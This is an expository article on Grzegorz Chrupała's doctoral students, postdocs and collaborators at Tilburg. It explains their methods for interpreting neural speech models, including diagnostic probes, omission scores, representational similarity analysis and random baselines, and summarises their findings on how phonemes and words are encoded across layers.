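# Grzegorz Chrupała's doctoral students and postdocs, and their influence on the interpretability of neural speech models

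## Who worked with Chrupała, and in what role

Grzegorz Chrupała is an associate professor in the Department of Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He studies how neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers, learn language from speech and images. Since about 2015, he and a few doctoral students and postdocs have examined how these networks represent speech sounds, words and meanings. Their work is part of interpretability research, the study of what trained networks store and how they produce their output.

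Most of this work is joint with Afra Alishahi, Professor of Computational Linguistics in the same department, who builds computer models of how people acquire language. The two have published together since at least 2015. According to Tilburg University, they shared the best paper award at CoNLL 2017, a conference on computational language learning, and an Outstanding Paper Award at the end of 2023 for work with Hosein Mohebbi, a doctoral student, and Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam. They also supervised together, so few students can be called Chrupała's alone.

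### What it means to interpret a speech model

A speech model receives a recording as a long series of measurements of a sound wave. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer below. The list of numbers a layer produces for a piece of input, such as a short stretch of sound, is called a representation (or activation). In the base version of wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech model from 2020, each of the twelve main layers produces 768 numbers for roughly every 20 milliseconds of sound. These numbers result from training and nobody assigns them a meaning, so a researcher who wants to know whether the sixth layer distinguishes "b" from "p" has to run an experiment.

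The group has repeatedly worked with two kinds of model. A visually grounded model learns to match sentences or spoken descriptions with the corresponding pictures or video. A self-supervised speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0, learns from untranscribed recordings by predicting hidden parts of the signal. When the input is sound, neither kind is given labels for words or phonemes (speech sounds that can distinguish one word from another). If the network's representations still encode words and phonemes, it has learned to detect them in the signal.

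Researchers usually test what a layer of a neural speech model encodes with a probe, also called a diagnostic classifier. They freeze the trained network, run recordings through it and collect the layer's representation *h* of each stretch of sound, along with a label such as the phoneme. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from *h* alone. In the simplest version, it computes *Wh + b* to get one score per phoneme and picks the highest; training adjusts only *W* and *b*. If the classifier does well on recordings it wasn't trained on, the researchers infer that the layer encodes phonemes.

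A probe's high accuracy does not always show that the network learned the probed information in training. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, discuss a result by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, who probed text networks for grammatical categories and got quite high accuracy even from networks with random, untrained weights. An untrained network still passes along information about nearby words, and the probe can learn the rest by itself. The random baseline therefore repeats the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, and only the difference between the two scores is evidence of what training added.

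*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary probes do not allow a direct comparison of how much different features contribute to a representation, and that correlations between features can affect the result. Even when a probe beats its baseline, its score does not establish that the network uses the information. Mario Giulianelli and his co-authors addressed this problem in the paper that won the prize at the 2018 workshop covered by Alishahi and colleagues. They probed a language model for whether a subject was singular or plural, then shifted the model's internal states in the direction that would have corrected the probe's mistakes. The model's own predictions improved, which is better evidence that it uses the information than any probing score.

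Speech poses a further difficulty because, unlike written text, it does not come with its words already separated. Chrupała (2023) observes in *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* that finding the words is itself an unsolved research problem, because the same word varies so much from one utterance to the next, and the signal also carries the speaker's identity, mood and tempo along with background noise. When a method highlights the most important part of an input, the result is easy to interpret if that part is a word, but even an expert may learn little from a highlighted patch of a spectrogram (a picture of the frequencies in a sound over time). Andreas Krug and Sebastian Stober reported this problem at the 2018 workshop. When they traced individual decisions of a speech recogniser back to its input, they rarely found patterns they could interpret. They got somewhat clearer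 patterns by averaging all the moments that the network had assigned to the same letter.

### The supervision record

Dutch doctorates have two kinds of formal supervisor. The promotor has the right to confer the degree, and the copromotor supervises alongside the promotor. According to Rianne de Heide's page *Group*, only full professors and some associate professors at certain universities have this right. The titles therefore depend partly on rank and are weak evidence of who supervised a student from week to week.

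| Person | Position | Supervisors or senior colleagues | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ákos Kádár | Doctoral student, Tilburg | Promotores Eric Postma and Afra Alishahi; copromotor Chrupała | Tilburg, 13 November 2019 |
| Lieke Gelderloos | Doctoral student, Tilburg | No supervisor on record | No thesis on Tilburg's list to January 2022 |
| Bertrand Higy | Postdoc, Tilburg | Chrupała and Alishahi | Earlier, at the Italian Institute of Technology |
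| Chris Emmery | Doctoral student, Tilburg | Chrupała, Eric Postma and Walter Daelemans | Tilburg, 13 January 2023 |
| Hosein Mohebbi | Doctoral student, Tilburg | Alishahi, Willem Zuidema and Chrupała | Defence without a date in late 2025 |
| Gaofei Shen | Doctoral student, Tilburg | Works with Chrupała | No defence on record |
| Gabriele Sarti | Doctoral student, Groningen | Arianna Bisazza, Malvina Nissim and Chrupała | Groningen, 11 December 2025 |
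| Mitja Nikolaus | Co-author, no Tilburg post on record | Laurent Prévot and Abdellah Fourtassi | Aix-Marseille, 27 October 2023 |

The formal titles of Kádár's supervisors need to be read with care. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Learning visually grounded and multilingual representations* (2019), Kádár thanks Alishahi as his main supervisor, who gave him the position, and Chrupała as his second supervisor, who joined the project. Postma, the only full professor of the three, oversaw the process and helped most towards the end. Kádár's website mentions only Chrupała and Alishahi, in that order. The thesis is the better source because he wrote it at the time and distinguished their roles. He later worked at Samsung AI and Borealis AI in Toronto, then at Explosion, the company behind the language-processing library spaCy. He now works on music generation at AIVA.

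His is also the only thesis with Chrupała as a supervisor in Tilburg University's *Dissertations Tilburg center for Cognition and Communication*, a list of 78 theses from 2008 to January 2022. Alishahi is listed as a supervisor of two, his and Yevgen Matusevych's 2016 thesis on bilingual learning, which Ad Backus also supervised.

Gelderloos is missing from the list, although she was a PhD student in the Tilburg department when she gave the talk *Active word learning through self-supervision*. Chrupała co-authored five of the six papers from 2016 to 2021 on the ACL Anthology's page *Lieke Gelderloos*, and Alishahi co-authored four of those five. This makes it likely that one or both supervised her, but it does not show who held which role.

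Higy came to Tilburg after a doctorate on recognising spoken commands for robots. His postdoc was part of a project on visually grounded speech that Chrupała led with Alishahi. The funder, the Netherlands eScience Center, describes the project in *Can we teach AI’s speech by simulating young children’s ability to learn* (2020). Higy later took another postdoc at Radboud University in Nijmegen, where he continued to analyse speech networks.

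Emmery was one of Chrupała's doctoral students, but his thesis does not contribute to the study of speech models. *User-centered security in natural language processing* (Emmery, 2023) studies software that infers personal traits from a person's writing and software that detects cyberbullying, and tests both by altering texts to make the software fail. Emmery is now an assistant professor at Tilburg, where he audits algorithms.

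The remaining doctorates in the Netherlands belong to InDeep, a research consortium on interpretability. Mohebbi started in November 2021 and spent early 2024 visiting Ivan Titov at the University of Edinburgh. His contract had ended by late 2025, when InDeep's *News and Newsletter* reported that his defence had not yet been scheduled. He was due to speak on interpretability for speech models at Utrecht NLP Hub's *NLP@U period-2 meeting* (2025), held in January 2026.

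Shen previously did a master's in voice technology at Groningen, and InDeep's *PhD Students* lists his topic as analysis and control techniques for spoken language applications. Chrupała is the only senior colleague mentioned there. Alishahi has also co-authored Shen's papers, including one from 2026. Charlotte Pouw, another InDeep doctoral student who analyses speech models, works with Zuidema and Alishahi and so is outside Chrupała's own group.

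Sarti's thesis, which earned him the distinction *cum laude*, is about text. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała, Nissim and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that first finds the words in a translation that change when the model is given the preceding sentences, then traces each one to the earlier words that caused the change. They compared those earlier words with the ones human annotators had marked, to check whether the model relied on context in a way a person would find sensible.

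Nikolaus was never Chrupała's doctoral student. He did his whole doctorate, on communicative feedback in children's language acquisition, in Aix-Marseille University's speech and language laboratory, according to the university's *Monsieur Mitja NIKOLAUS*, which mentions no post or visit at Tilburg. He co-authored papers with the Tilburg pair, notably "Learning English with Peppa Pig" (2022).

### What Chrupała and Alishahi built together

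In 2018 Chrupała and Alishahi organised BlackboxNLP with Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University. It was the first workshop devoted to analysing neural networks for natural language processing (NLP), and was held in Brussels on 1 November alongside EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences. In their preface, *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi (2018) write that they organised the workshop because neural networks had made language systems more accurate but had also made it harder to understand what the systems had learned. They received 76 submissions, and the programme had three keynotes, eight talks and 47 posters. More than 600 people at the conference signed up for the workshop.

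Chrupała helped to organise the first three editions of the workshop, according to InDeep's *Members*. Mohebbi was among the organisers from 2023 to 2025, so a second generation from Tilburg also helped to run the field's main meeting. Kádár and Gelderloos had reviewed papers for the first edition. The organisers designed the workshop for the whole field, and most of the work at the first meeting concerned text. Chrupała's and Mohebbi's roles as organisers are therefore stronger evidence of their standing in interpretability as a whole than of their influence on speech research.

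Three other reviewers from 2018, Zuidema, Bisazza and Antske Fokkens, later joined Chrupała and Alishahi as principal investigators of InDeep ("Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound"). The consortium has nine principal investigators at five Dutch universities: Amsterdam, Tilburg, Groningen, Radboud and the Free University in Amsterdam. The Dutch research council NWO granted it 2 million euros for mid-2021 to mid-2026. Ten partners also contributed in kind: the telecoms company KPN, Textkernel, Deloitte, AIgent, the music service Chordify, Global Textware, the research organisation TNO, Floodtags, Waag and the museum muZIEum.

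The partners matter because InDeep set out to test whether interpretability is useful in practice. Its plan has three kinds of task. "Justification" tasks are meant to give users meaningful feedback on a system's output, for instance when searching medical documents. "Augmentation" tasks use expert knowledge to improve a model's performance, and "interaction" tasks let users influence a system's behaviour, for instance by adapting a speech recogniser to an unfamiliar accent. The consortium funded doctorates and put Tilburg's speech researchers in regular contact with phoneticians and music researchers elsewhere, and a joint team taught the tutorial *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* at Interspeech 2025.

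Zuidema leads InDeep, and much of its work concerns text or music. Chrupała prioritizes speech, and in 2023 he argued that the rest of his field should too.

### The case for speech over text

Chrupała begins his argument with the fact that humans spoke long before a few societies invented writing in the last few thousand years. Many languages still have no standard written form. Children learn to speak with little or no explicit teaching, but need hundreds of hours of instruction to read and write. (He counts sign languages as "spoken" because they are also a primary form of communication.) NLP nevertheless treats text as the normal form of language. Chrupała searched the titles in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for "speech", "spoken" and "audio", and found that fewer than 6% of papers a year since 2010 have used any of them. The share peaked at about 20% in 1989 because of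 a single workshop that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had organised.

Chrupała thinks this neglect harms research. Writing drops most of what a voice conveys about the speaker's identity and feelings, along with most intonation and rhythm, and writers edit out the hesitations and false starts of real conversation. Findings about networks trained on text may therefore not hold for speech. This matters most when researchers use networks to study how infants learn language, because infants don't learn from transcripts. He also expects practical gains, such as tools for unwritten languages and dialogue systems that respond to tone of voice. The technical barrier has also fallen, since the best models for speech and for text now share the same basic design, the Transformer. Each layer of a Transformer updates every position in the input with information from other positions.

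The hardest objection is based on how well text models perform, and Chrupała himself provides the evidence. The 2021 ZeroSpeech challenge tested speech models on telling phonemes apart, recognising real words, judging grammar and matching human ratings of word similarity. On the last three, models trained on written text did better, often by large margins. An engineer could reasonably conclude that speech should be transcribed and then processed by a text model.

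Chrupała replies that such tests give almost no credit for what speech adds, such as pitch, loudness and tempo. He is right about the tests, but his reply is incomplete, because the speech models were behind at recognising words and noticing bad grammar, which any competent listener can do. The objection stands as engineering advice for 2021. It is much weaker against using speech models to study human learning, where a text model's better score is irrelevant if no child could learn from the same material.

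P. G. Aaron and R. Malatesha Joshi argued in 2006 that written language is as natural as spoken language, contrary to Chrupała's premise. He cites them in a footnote but does not address their argument, so the word "natural" in his title is less well supported than the rest of the paper. His practical case does not depend on that premise. Speech is what infants hear, and it is harder to learn from than text. He notes that learning from speech becomes much easier when a network also receives visual input showing what the speaker is talking about, and his group had been training networks on pictures and their descriptions since 2015.

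## From captioned pictures to spoken descriptions, 2015 to 2018

The first of the group's picture-trained networks, Imaginet, took written captions as its input. Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi (2015), in *Learning language through pictures*, built it from two recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a running representation after each word. Both start from the same word vectors (learned lists of numbers, one per word). The visual pathway processes the whole caption and then predicts the matching picture, in the form of 4,096 numbers that an existing image-recognition network computes from the photograph. The textual pathway predicts the next word at every position. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

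L = αL_text + (1 − α)L_picture

With α set to 0.1, the picture error has nine times the weight of the text error. The training data came from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with about five captions each. By Kádár's count, the training set has 83,000 photographs and 414,000 captions.

On a benchmark of 3,000 word pairs, training on both pictures and text produced word vectors whose similarity matched human ratings more closely than training on either alone. The correlation was 0.63 for the combined version, 0.57 for pictures only and 0.53 for text only. When Chrupała and colleagues shuffled the words of a caption, even the picture-only version became worse at finding the right photograph, so it must have used word order to some extent.

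### The omission score

Scores like these don't reveal which words in a sentence matter to the network. In the fourth chapter of his thesis, Kádár measured this by deleting one word at a time and recording how far the representation of the sentence moved:

omission(i, S) = 1 − cos(h(S), h(S without word i))

Here h(S) is the representation after the last word of sentence S, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

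As an invented example, suppose a network represented each sentence with two numbers instead of about a thousand, and "the black dog is running" was (3, 4). Without "black", the sentence becomes (4, 3). The cosine between the two is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, so the omission score for "black" is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Without "dog", the sentence becomes (5, 0), the cosine with the original is 15/25 = 0.60, and the score is 0.40. By this measure, "dog" contributes ten times as much as "black".

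One of the real captions was "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open". In the visual pathway, "baby" and "bed" had the highest scores. The photograph that best matched the full caption showed a baby on a bed with a laptop. When "baby" was deleted, the best match was a photograph of a grown man lying on a bed. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2016), an earlier version of the study, has a similar example in which deleting "pizza" brought up a table of salads.

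Kádár computed the scores for the captions of 5,000 photographs that the networks had not trained on, and added a separate language model that never received pictures. In the visual pathway, nouns had high scores, adjectives lower ones and verbs lower still, while words such as "the" and "of" hardly mattered. The textual pathway was sensitive to the loss of almost any word, and depended more than the visual pathway on determiners, pronouns, prepositions and finite verbs. Most of these results were to be expected from the two training tasks, and Kádár treats them as a check that the method works. The low scores for verbs surprised him, because describing a scene usually requires a verb. He suggests that predicting still pictures is a poor way to learn verbs.

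He then asked whether the same word matters more in some grammatical roles than in others. He fitted regressions that predict a word's omission score from the word itself, its position and its role, such as subject or object. The table gives the share of variance each regression explained on held-out captions. The last row is for a control network that learns to predict pictures by adding up word vectors, so it cannot represent word order.

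| Network | Word only | Word and position | Word and role | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pathway | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.515 | 0.523 |
| Textual pathway | 0.364 | 0.703 | 0.451 | 0.715 |
| Separate language model | 0.358 | 0.586 | 0.415 | 0.601 |
| Order-blind control | 0.654 | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.670 |

A word's position matters greatly for the two text-trained networks, partly because the method compares representations at the end of the sentence, where a language model depends most on recent words. In the visual pathway, words at the start of the caption also have extra influence, probably because captions tend to name the main object first.

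For the visual pathway, role adds more than position does, and Kádár takes this as a sign that the pathway learned something about sentence structure. The evidence is thin, because role raises the explained variance by 0.025 for the visual pathway but also by 0.016 for the control, which has no access to structure. (Kádár attributes the control's gain to words missing from the fitting data.) His breakdown by word is more persuasive. "Clock", "dog" and "zebra" all scored much higher as the subject of a sentence than as the second item after "and". However, he gives this breakdown only for the visual pathway, so the difference may arise because captions with "and" contain more nouns, which would lower each noun's score.

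Finally, Kádár measured how much the value of a single unit, one of the numbers in a representation, reveals about the preceding words and about the preceding sequence of grammatical roles. Compared with units in the visual pathway, those in the textual pathway were more closely tied to grammatical sequences than to particular words.

### From words to phonemes

Written captions are already divided into words, but Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016) removed these divisions in *From phonemes to images*. They used a speech synthesiser's pronunciation rules to turn the MS-COCO captions into phonemes, then deleted the stress marks, pauses and word boundaries, leaving each caption as one unbroken string. Their network processed the string one phoneme at a time through three stacked recurrent layers of 1,024 units each, and predicted the picture's features from the top layer's final state.

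The network learned the task, ranking the correct photograph for a caption among the top five out of 5,000 in 18.0% of cases. The figure was 20.5% for a recurrent network that received whole words and 15.8% for a model that added up word vectors.

Gelderloos and Chrupała then ran four tests on each layer. First, they used a probe to predict whether a phoneme was the last in its word; always answering "no" would be right 71% of the time. The second and third tests compared pairs of single words. They correlated the similarity of the two words' representations with human ratings of similarity in meaning, and with edit distance, the share of phonemes that must change to turn one word into the other. Fourth, they found each caption's nearest neighbour in the layer and measured how far the shared phonemes were from the end of the caption.

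| Layer | Word-boundary accuracy | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with edit distance | Mean distance of shared phonemes from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom) | 0.88 | 0.09 | −0.30 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.21 | −0.24 | 14.9 |
| 3 (top) | 0.82 | 0.28 | −0.15 | 16.8 |

The correlation with edit distance is negative because words that differ less in sound have more similar representations. All four columns change steadily from bottom to top. For "A metallic bench on a path in the park", the nearest neighbour in layer 1 was "A man riding a bicycle on a path in a park", which ends in nearly the same sounds. In layer 3 it was "A stone park bench sitting in an empty green park", which describes a similar scene.

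The word-boundary result is weaker than it looks. A classifier given only the last two phonemes, without any input from the network, reached 0.87, and one given the last four reached 0.95. The bottom layer may therefore do little more than retain the most recent sounds. The correlations with meaning are better evidence of learning, because phonemes alone don't show that two different-sounding words have similar meanings.

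### Learning from the speech signal

Phoneme symbols are tidier than the speech infants hear. In *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017) replaced them with sound. They used Flickr8K, which has 8,000 photographs with five captions each, and recordings of crowd workers reading those captions aloud. For the much larger MS-COCO dataset, they generated the speech with Google's text-to-speech system, which had a single voice, an even tempo and no background noise.

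The network receives a short list of numbers describing the frequencies in the sound every 10 milliseconds. A first layer, a convolution, shortens this sequence by combining neighbouring time steps. A stack of recurrent layers follows, five for MS-COCO and four for Flickr8K. An attention step then forms a weighted average of the top layer over time, with weights learned in training, and the result is a single representation of the utterance, the embedding. A separate, simpler component converts picture features into a list of the same length. For a matching utterance u and picture i, and a picture i′ that does not match, the training penalty is

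max(0, α + d(u, i) − d(u, i′))

where d is the cosine distance. The penalty falls to zero once the right picture is closer than the wrong one by at least the margin α. A second term does the same for wrong utterances.

On the human speech of Flickr8K, the speech network ranked the correct picture among the top ten of 1,000 for 25.3% of utterances. An earlier convolutional network by David Harwath and James Glass reached 17.9%, and a comparable network with written input reached 49.4%. The gap between speech and text was smaller on synthetic speech, at 44.4% against 56.5%. The speech network did better than the text network on some captions with spelling mistakes. For example, it found the right picture for a "birtd" in flight, presumably because the synthesised word still sounded much like "bird".

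Chrupała and colleagues then tested the layers, moving from form towards meaning:

- **Utterance length.** A regression predicted the number of words best from layer 2 for MS-COCO and from layers 3 and 4 for Flickr8K.
- **Word presence.** A classifier judged whether a given word occurred in the utterance, where guessing gives 0.50. Accuracy peaked at 0.79 in layer 4 for synthetic speech and at 0.65 in layer 3 for human speech.
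- **Sentence similarity.** Agreement with human ratings of how related two sentences are rose up to layer 4 and fell in layer 5. Agreement with similarity in spelling peaked earlier.
- **Homonyms.** For 34 pairs such as "sale" and "sail", a classifier had to tell which word the utterance contained. The two sound the same, so only the rest of the sentence can help. The task became easier towards the top.

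Chrupała and colleagues suspected that agreement dropped in layer 5 because this top layer had adapted to the style of MS-COCO captions, whereas the human ratings were for sentences from other sources. When they compared the speech network with the text network on MS-COCO captions instead, agreement rose with each layer, consistent with the idea that meaning accumulates upwards.

The training task explains why later layers encode less about form and more about meaning. The final embedding has to lie close to that of a picture, which contains no information about how words sound. The network needs the sounds to tell words apart, but after that they don't help it match the picture. The change is gradual, though. Word presence, which the paper counts as form, was easiest to detect in the fourth of five layers.

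### Where the network encodes phonemes

Cognitive scientists want to know whether such networks develop anything like phonemes, which is one of the field's central questions according to Chrupała's survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021). Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017) addressed this question using the network already trained on synthetic MS-COCO speech. Their paper, *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, won the CoNLL best paper award.

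They first aligned 5,000 utterances with their phonemes and averaged each layer's representation over the duration of each phoneme. They then trained a probe to identify phonemes on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. It did poorly on the sound input and the convolutional layer, best on recurrent layers 1 and 2, and gradually worse on the layers above. The top recurrent layer still encoded a good deal about phonemes.

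The second test, which needs no trained classifier, uses triples of syllables such as "be", "me" and "my". It counts a success when the representation of "my" is closer to "me", with which it shares a consonant, than to "be". Over 34,288 triples, where guessing gives 0.50, accuracy was 0.72 for the sound input and 0.73 for the convolutional layer. The five recurrent layers scored 0.83, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77 and 0.75. The final embedding scored 0.67, so phonemes were harder to tell apart there than in the sound input. Vowels were the easiest to distinguish when both candidates came from the same class, but they lost the most accuracy in the higher layers.

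For the third test, Alishahi and colleagues used an algorithm to group the phonemes by the similarity of their representations, then compared the groups with the classes that linguists use, such as vowels, nasals and plosives. The match improved markedly at the first recurrent layer but was imperfect. The algorithm placed "b" and "g" near vowels made with rounded lips and the tongue at the back of the mouth, which involve some of the same lip or tongue movements.

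The last test used 25 pairs of synonyms. The researchers swapped one synonym for the other in the same sentences, and a classifier had to tell which one the utterance contained. This would be impossible if a representation kept only the meaning. The classifier made few errors with any of the five recurrent layers and many more with the final embedding, so most of the information about form is lost in the attention step.

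The study's main strength is that several methods agree, and the researchers argue that any single analysis can mislead. But they compared the network only with its input and did not include a random baseline. The group added one when it re-examined the phonology results in 2020.

### The objection about synthetic speech

The whole phonology study, and half of the layer tests in the study before it, used a single synthetic voice, which lacked most of the variation that makes real speech hard to learn from. Alishahi and colleagues acknowledged this but said the available collections of natural speech with pictures were too small to train such a network reliably. The Flickr8K results give some support to critics of the use of synthetic speech, since word presence was much harder to detect in human speech.

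Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, adds a second objection, that the findings might depend on the network design, because the Tilburg studies used recurrent networks while others used convolutional ones. He reports that he and Khazar Khorrami tested both points in 2021 by training both kinds of network on both synthetic and real speech. Information about phonemes was most prominent in the early layers, syllables in the middle layers and words in the deeper layers, whatever the network or the speech. The pattern also held for recordings of speech to infants that the networks had not been trained on. This is the most direct answer to these objections, but it concerns only the order in which phonemes, syllables and words appear across the layers, and does not mean that natural speech is as easy to learn from as synthetic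 speech.

Researchers also cannot use a single voice to test whether a network learns to disregard who is speaking. Separate evidence comes from a visually grounded speech model that Drexler and Glass analysed in 2017. Its representations contained more linguistic information and less information about the speaker than the sound features did, according to Chrupała's follow-up paper *Symbolic inductive bias for visually grounded learning of spoken language* (2018).

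Merkx, Scholten and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling word learning and recognition using visually grounded speech*, trained a recurrent network on the human recordings of Flickr8K and played it single words. The network retrieved suitable pictures for nouns and distinguished singular from plural. Like people, it found words harder to recognize when many others began with the same sounds. Räsänen says it learned verbs poorly and attributes this to the use of still images. That fits the low omission scores Kádár had found for verbs in a text-based network years earlier.

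Even natural recordings of captions differ from what infants hear, because parents seldom describe everything in view. In 2025 Khorrami and Räsänen cut down a captioned dataset to simulate two to six months of experience, with common objects named only as often as home observations suggest. Their network, which had first learned from sound alone, still learned words. The study addresses how much evidence a child gets, but its captions were again synthetic.

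### What other researchers took from the work

The clearest case of uptake is Havard's (2021) doctoral thesis from Grenoble, *Lexical emergence from context*, which Chrupała helped to examine. Havard describes the 2017 network as the first recurrent model of visually grounded speech he knows of. He prefers recurrent networks for studying how children learn words because these networks process speech in order, as listeners do. He concludes from the layer tests that the network builds up word-like units gradually. His reading of the synonym test is less exact. He says that information about form is already lost in the top recurrent layer, where the original study still found few errors.

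Havard then studied how the network uses individual words. He trained one recurrent network on English and another on Japanese and examined their attention weights. Alishahi and colleagues had found that attention filters out form. Both networks gave the most weight to nouns, and the Japanese one also gave weight to "ga", a particle that marks the preceding word as the subject. Next he played the network single words cut off at different points, and found that the beginning of a word mattered most for retrieving the right picture. Havard also notes that by 2019 Merkx had extended the Tilburg design with attention at every layer and processing in both directions. The extended network found pictures more accurately, but it used sounds that a human listener would not have heard yet.

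Räsänen uses the two 2017 speech studies to argue that infants need not set out to learn phonemes or words, because both can emerge as by-products of predicting what goes with what. The Tilburg results support this, since the network's only task was to match speech with pictures. He also cites a 2023 study with Khorrami in which knowledge of phonemes came first, then words, then links between words and objects, even when training emphasised pictures throughout. He likens the phoneme groups to patterns in recordings of human brain activity. Alishahi and colleagues modelled their clustering test on a study of such recordings, but they did not compare their network with brain data directly, so the likeness is only qualitative.

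## Testing the methods of analysis, 2019 to 2022

The 2017 phonology study had no random baseline. A year later, Zhang and Bowman got high probing scores from untrained text networks, which made the omission harder to ignore. Researchers were also quickly proposing new methods of analysis, but Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi noted in *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) that few systematic studies had compared the methods' strengths and weaknesses.

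Probes were also harder to apply to the grammar of a whole sentence. A simple probe can predict a label or a number, but linguists describe this grammar with a tree, in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. A probe that predicted whole trees might be no simpler than the network under study.

### Representational similarity analysis

In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) avoided this second problem by using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists had introduced in 2008 to study brain activity. RSA compares two descriptions of the same items by computing the similarity of every pair of items under each description, then correlating the two lists of similarities.

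An invented example uses the spoken words "cat", "cap" and "hat". The first description of each word is its string of phonemes, and the similarity of two strings is 1 minus the share of phonemes that must change to turn one into the other. The second is a network's representation of the word, compared by cosine similarity. The table gives the three pairwise similarities for the phoneme strings and for two imaginary networks.

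| Pair | Phoneme strings | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, cap | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| cat, hat | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| cap, hat | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The phoneme column has a correlation of 0.87 with network A, whose representations largely follow the sounds. Its correlation with network B is −0.99, because B represents the two kinds of headgear as similar although they share only a vowel. A real study needs far more than three pairs. Basic RSA involves no training, so unlike a probe, it cannot learn the answer from the labels. It also works for any kind of description whose similarity can be measured.

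For syntax trees, Chrupała and Alishahi used a tree kernel, which counts the fragments that two trees have in common. If K(t₁, t₂) is that count, the normalised similarity is

K′(t₁, t₂) = K(t₁, t₂) / √(K(t₁, t₁) × K(t₂, t₂))

Identical trees score 1 and trees with no common fragment score 0. Large fragments count in full when the parameter λ is 1 and count less when it is lower.

They first tried the method on an artificial language of arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)−(3+7)), where every operation keeps only the last digit of the result. Because the structure of each expression is known exactly, they could predict which networks should encode it. They trained three networks with the same design, one to compute the value of an expression, one to report the depth of its tree, and one to rewrite it with each operator in front of its numbers. Only the rewriting task requires most of the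 tree. The table compares an ordinary probe for tree depth with RSA against the trees (λ = 0.5). All scores are correlations.

| Network | Probe for tree depth | RSA with trees |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.80 | −0.33 |
| Trained to compute the value | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Trained to report the depth | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| Trained to rewrite the expression | 0.97 | 0.53 |

The untrained network's probe score of 0.80 was higher than that of the network that had learned to compute values, and would have looked like good evidence of learning to anyone who didn't know its source. RSA picked out the rewriting network, as expected, but its scores also had to be compared with the untrained baseline. The untrained network's RSA score was well below zero because the network represented almost all expressions as similar, while the tree kernel rated most pairs as very different. Because training started from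 that negative correlation, the raw score of 0.53 understates its effect.

Subtracting the baseline can be misleading, however. Chrupała and Alishahi also tested a hybrid method that describes each item by its similarity to 200 reference items, then trains a regression to predict the tree similarities from the network's similarities. The untrained network scored 0.63 and the rewriting network 0.96, but the difference of 0.33 is hard to interpret because the regression may rely on quite different properties of the two networks. They recommend reporting plain RSA scores alongside those from the hybrid method.

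They then tested two text networks, InferSent and BERT, on 2,002 English sentences. They replaced every word in the trees with the same placeholder so that shared vocabulary could not raise the scores. With λ at 1, the best layer of trained BERT had a correlation of 0.18 with the trees, compared with −0.07 for untrained BERT and −0.01 for word counts. When large fragments were discounted, word counts reached 0.18 and trained BERT 0.32. Training clearly added syntactic information, but the words in a sentence can account for much of a moderate score.

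### Probes and RSA on untrained speech networks

The 2020 study applied both methods to speech. It compared trained and untrained networks, and analyses of a single moment of sound (local) with analyses of the whole utterance (global).

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predicts the phoneme at that moment | Predicts which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance |
| RSA | Tests whether moments with similar representations have the same phoneme | Tests whether utterances with similar representations have similar phoneme strings |

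For the global analyses, the researchers combined the representations from all moments into one, either by plain averaging or with learned weights. They scored RSA by its correlation and the probes by relative error reduction, which is the share of errors a probe removes compared with always giving the most common answer. If that answer is wrong 80% of the time and the probe 20%, the score is (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75.

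They analysed three networks. The first was a Transformer for speech recognition, already trained on the LibriSpeech collection of audiobooks, with twelve layers in the part that processes sound. It got 2.6% of words wrong on clean test recordings and 5.7% on harder ones. The second was a recurrent network that matched the human recordings of Flickr8K with their photographs. The third used nearly the same recurrent design and the same recordings, but learned to transcribe them. Its error rate of 24.4% was poor for a speech recogniser, but the aim was to change the task while keeping the network as similar as possible.

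For the Transformer, every method except local RSA showed a large gap between the trained and untrained versions, and showed phonemes encoded most strongly in the layers just before the last. Local RSA gave low correlations throughout. The researchers suggest this is because most pairs of moments have different phonemes, and such an uneven yes-or-no variable limits how high a correlation can go.

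In the recurrent picture-matching network, by contrast, the local probe's scores for the trained and untrained versions were close at every layer, but the global methods' scores diverged from the first recurrent layer onwards. The recurrent transcribing network showed the same pattern, so picture matching was not the cause. If the researchers had used only the local probe, they would have concluded that training barely affects how recurrent networks encode phonemes.

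An untrained recurrent network helps a phoneme probe because each layer mixes the current output of the layer below with its own previous output. Even with random weights, this produces many new combinations of the sound features and adds information about the preceding sounds. A simple probe can then find combinations that separate the phonemes, and higher layers contain more such combinations. Engineers have used this effect since the early 2000s in reservoir computing, which leaves a recurrent network random and trains only a final component on its output.

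A Transformer with random weights lacks the recurrent network's advantage. Its first layer mixes every moment with all the others, without favouring neighbours, so the result is close to noise and the probe's score stays flat from layer to layer. Averaging over an utterance removes the recurrent network's advantage too, because its random values largely cancel out to near zero. This is why the global methods distinguished trained models from untrained ones much better.

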